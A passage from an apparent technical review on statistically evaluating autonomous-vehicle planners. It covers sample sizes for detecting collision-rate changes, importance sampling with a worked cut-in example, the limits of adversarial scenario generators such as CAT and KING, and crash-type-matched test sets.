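No test discussed here could detect such a rise. The standard deviation of SparseDrive's nuScenes collision rate over three training runs was 0.020 points, four times the break-even value. The 95% interval for the average of those runs is 0.038% to 0.138%, and its upper end is 0.044 points above the original rate. By the formula above, detecting a rise of 0.0047 points from 0.1% would take about seven million independent drives for each planner.

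The example shows only the scale of the problem and does not estimate road safety, because its numbers have different units. The 28.0% is a share of closed-loop drives in scenes that end in a collision unless somebody acts, while the nuScenes rate comes from open-loop plans. The 0.03% is the share of miles that Xu and colleagues judged unusual, not the share of encounters that are critical. If critical encounters are ten times rarer than that, a rise of 0.0005 percentage points in the collision rate in ordinary driving would be enough to cancel the gain. The calculation also counts a scrape and a high-speed crash as equally bad.

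### Can generated scenes estimate a real crash rate?

Waiting for real crashes takes too long. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, estimate that a vehicle as safe as a human driver would average about 100 million miles between fatal crashes. Randomly simulating ordinary traffic has the same problem. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that estimating a probability of 0.001 to within 1% of its value takes 10 million samples, and rarer events require more.

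Importance sampling offers a shortcut. The tester deliberately makes dangerous cases common and then corrects for having done so. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applies the idea to cut-ins, and *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) gives the general method. If $f(x)$ is the probability of scenario $x$ in real traffic and $g(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate is

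$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} I(x_n)\,\frac{f(x_n)}{g(x_n)},$$

where $I$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. A scenario that is 50 times as common in the test as on the road counts for one fiftieth of a crash.

In an invented example, 1% of real cut-ins leave a short gap and 99% leave a long one. A team runs 1,000 tests, half with short gaps and half with long ones.

| Gap | Share of real cut-ins | Share of tests | Weight | Crashes before retraining | Crashes after |
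|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 100 | 50 |
| Long | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1 | 2 |

The unweighted crash rate falls from 10.1% to 5.2%, but the weighted rate rises from 0.40% to 0.50% because one long-gap crash counts as much as 99 short-gap ones. The rise depends on a single additional crash, which is too little evidence to conclude that retraining made the planner worse. The team needs many more long-gap tests before claiming an improvement.

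The generators in this field can't currently supply these weights. The method requires a known probability for every test scenario, and every kind of scenario in which the planner might crash on the road must have some chance of appearing in the test. KING and STRIVE search for a crash and return what they find, so there is no $g(x)$ to divide by. CAT comes closer because its candidate paths have probabilities, but it always takes the path with the highest score, so the others have no chance of appearing. If it instead drew a path at random, favouring high scores, it could weight the results. The weighted results would still be only as accurate as DenseTNT's probabilities, and they would cover only the scenes and attackers that CAT starts from.

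Long scenes with many vehicles are even harder. Liu and Feng point out that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most such methods handle only short scenes with few road users. A KING scene with four adversaries has 640 adjustable numbers.

A less ambitious remedy is to match the mix of crash types to real crashes. NeuroNCAP's average gives stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles equal weight, regardless of how common each is on the road. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) instead generates a test set whose crash types broadly follow United States crash statistics, and uses it to test five planners in closed loop, two of them described as imitation-learned. The details within each type also matter, since *RCG* found that CAT and SEAL produce more extreme scenarios than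 its own method, which draws on real crashes. A test set matched in both respects would give a better idea of which crashes retraining prevents. To estimate a crash rate per mile, researchers would also need to know how often a planner meets each kind of danger.
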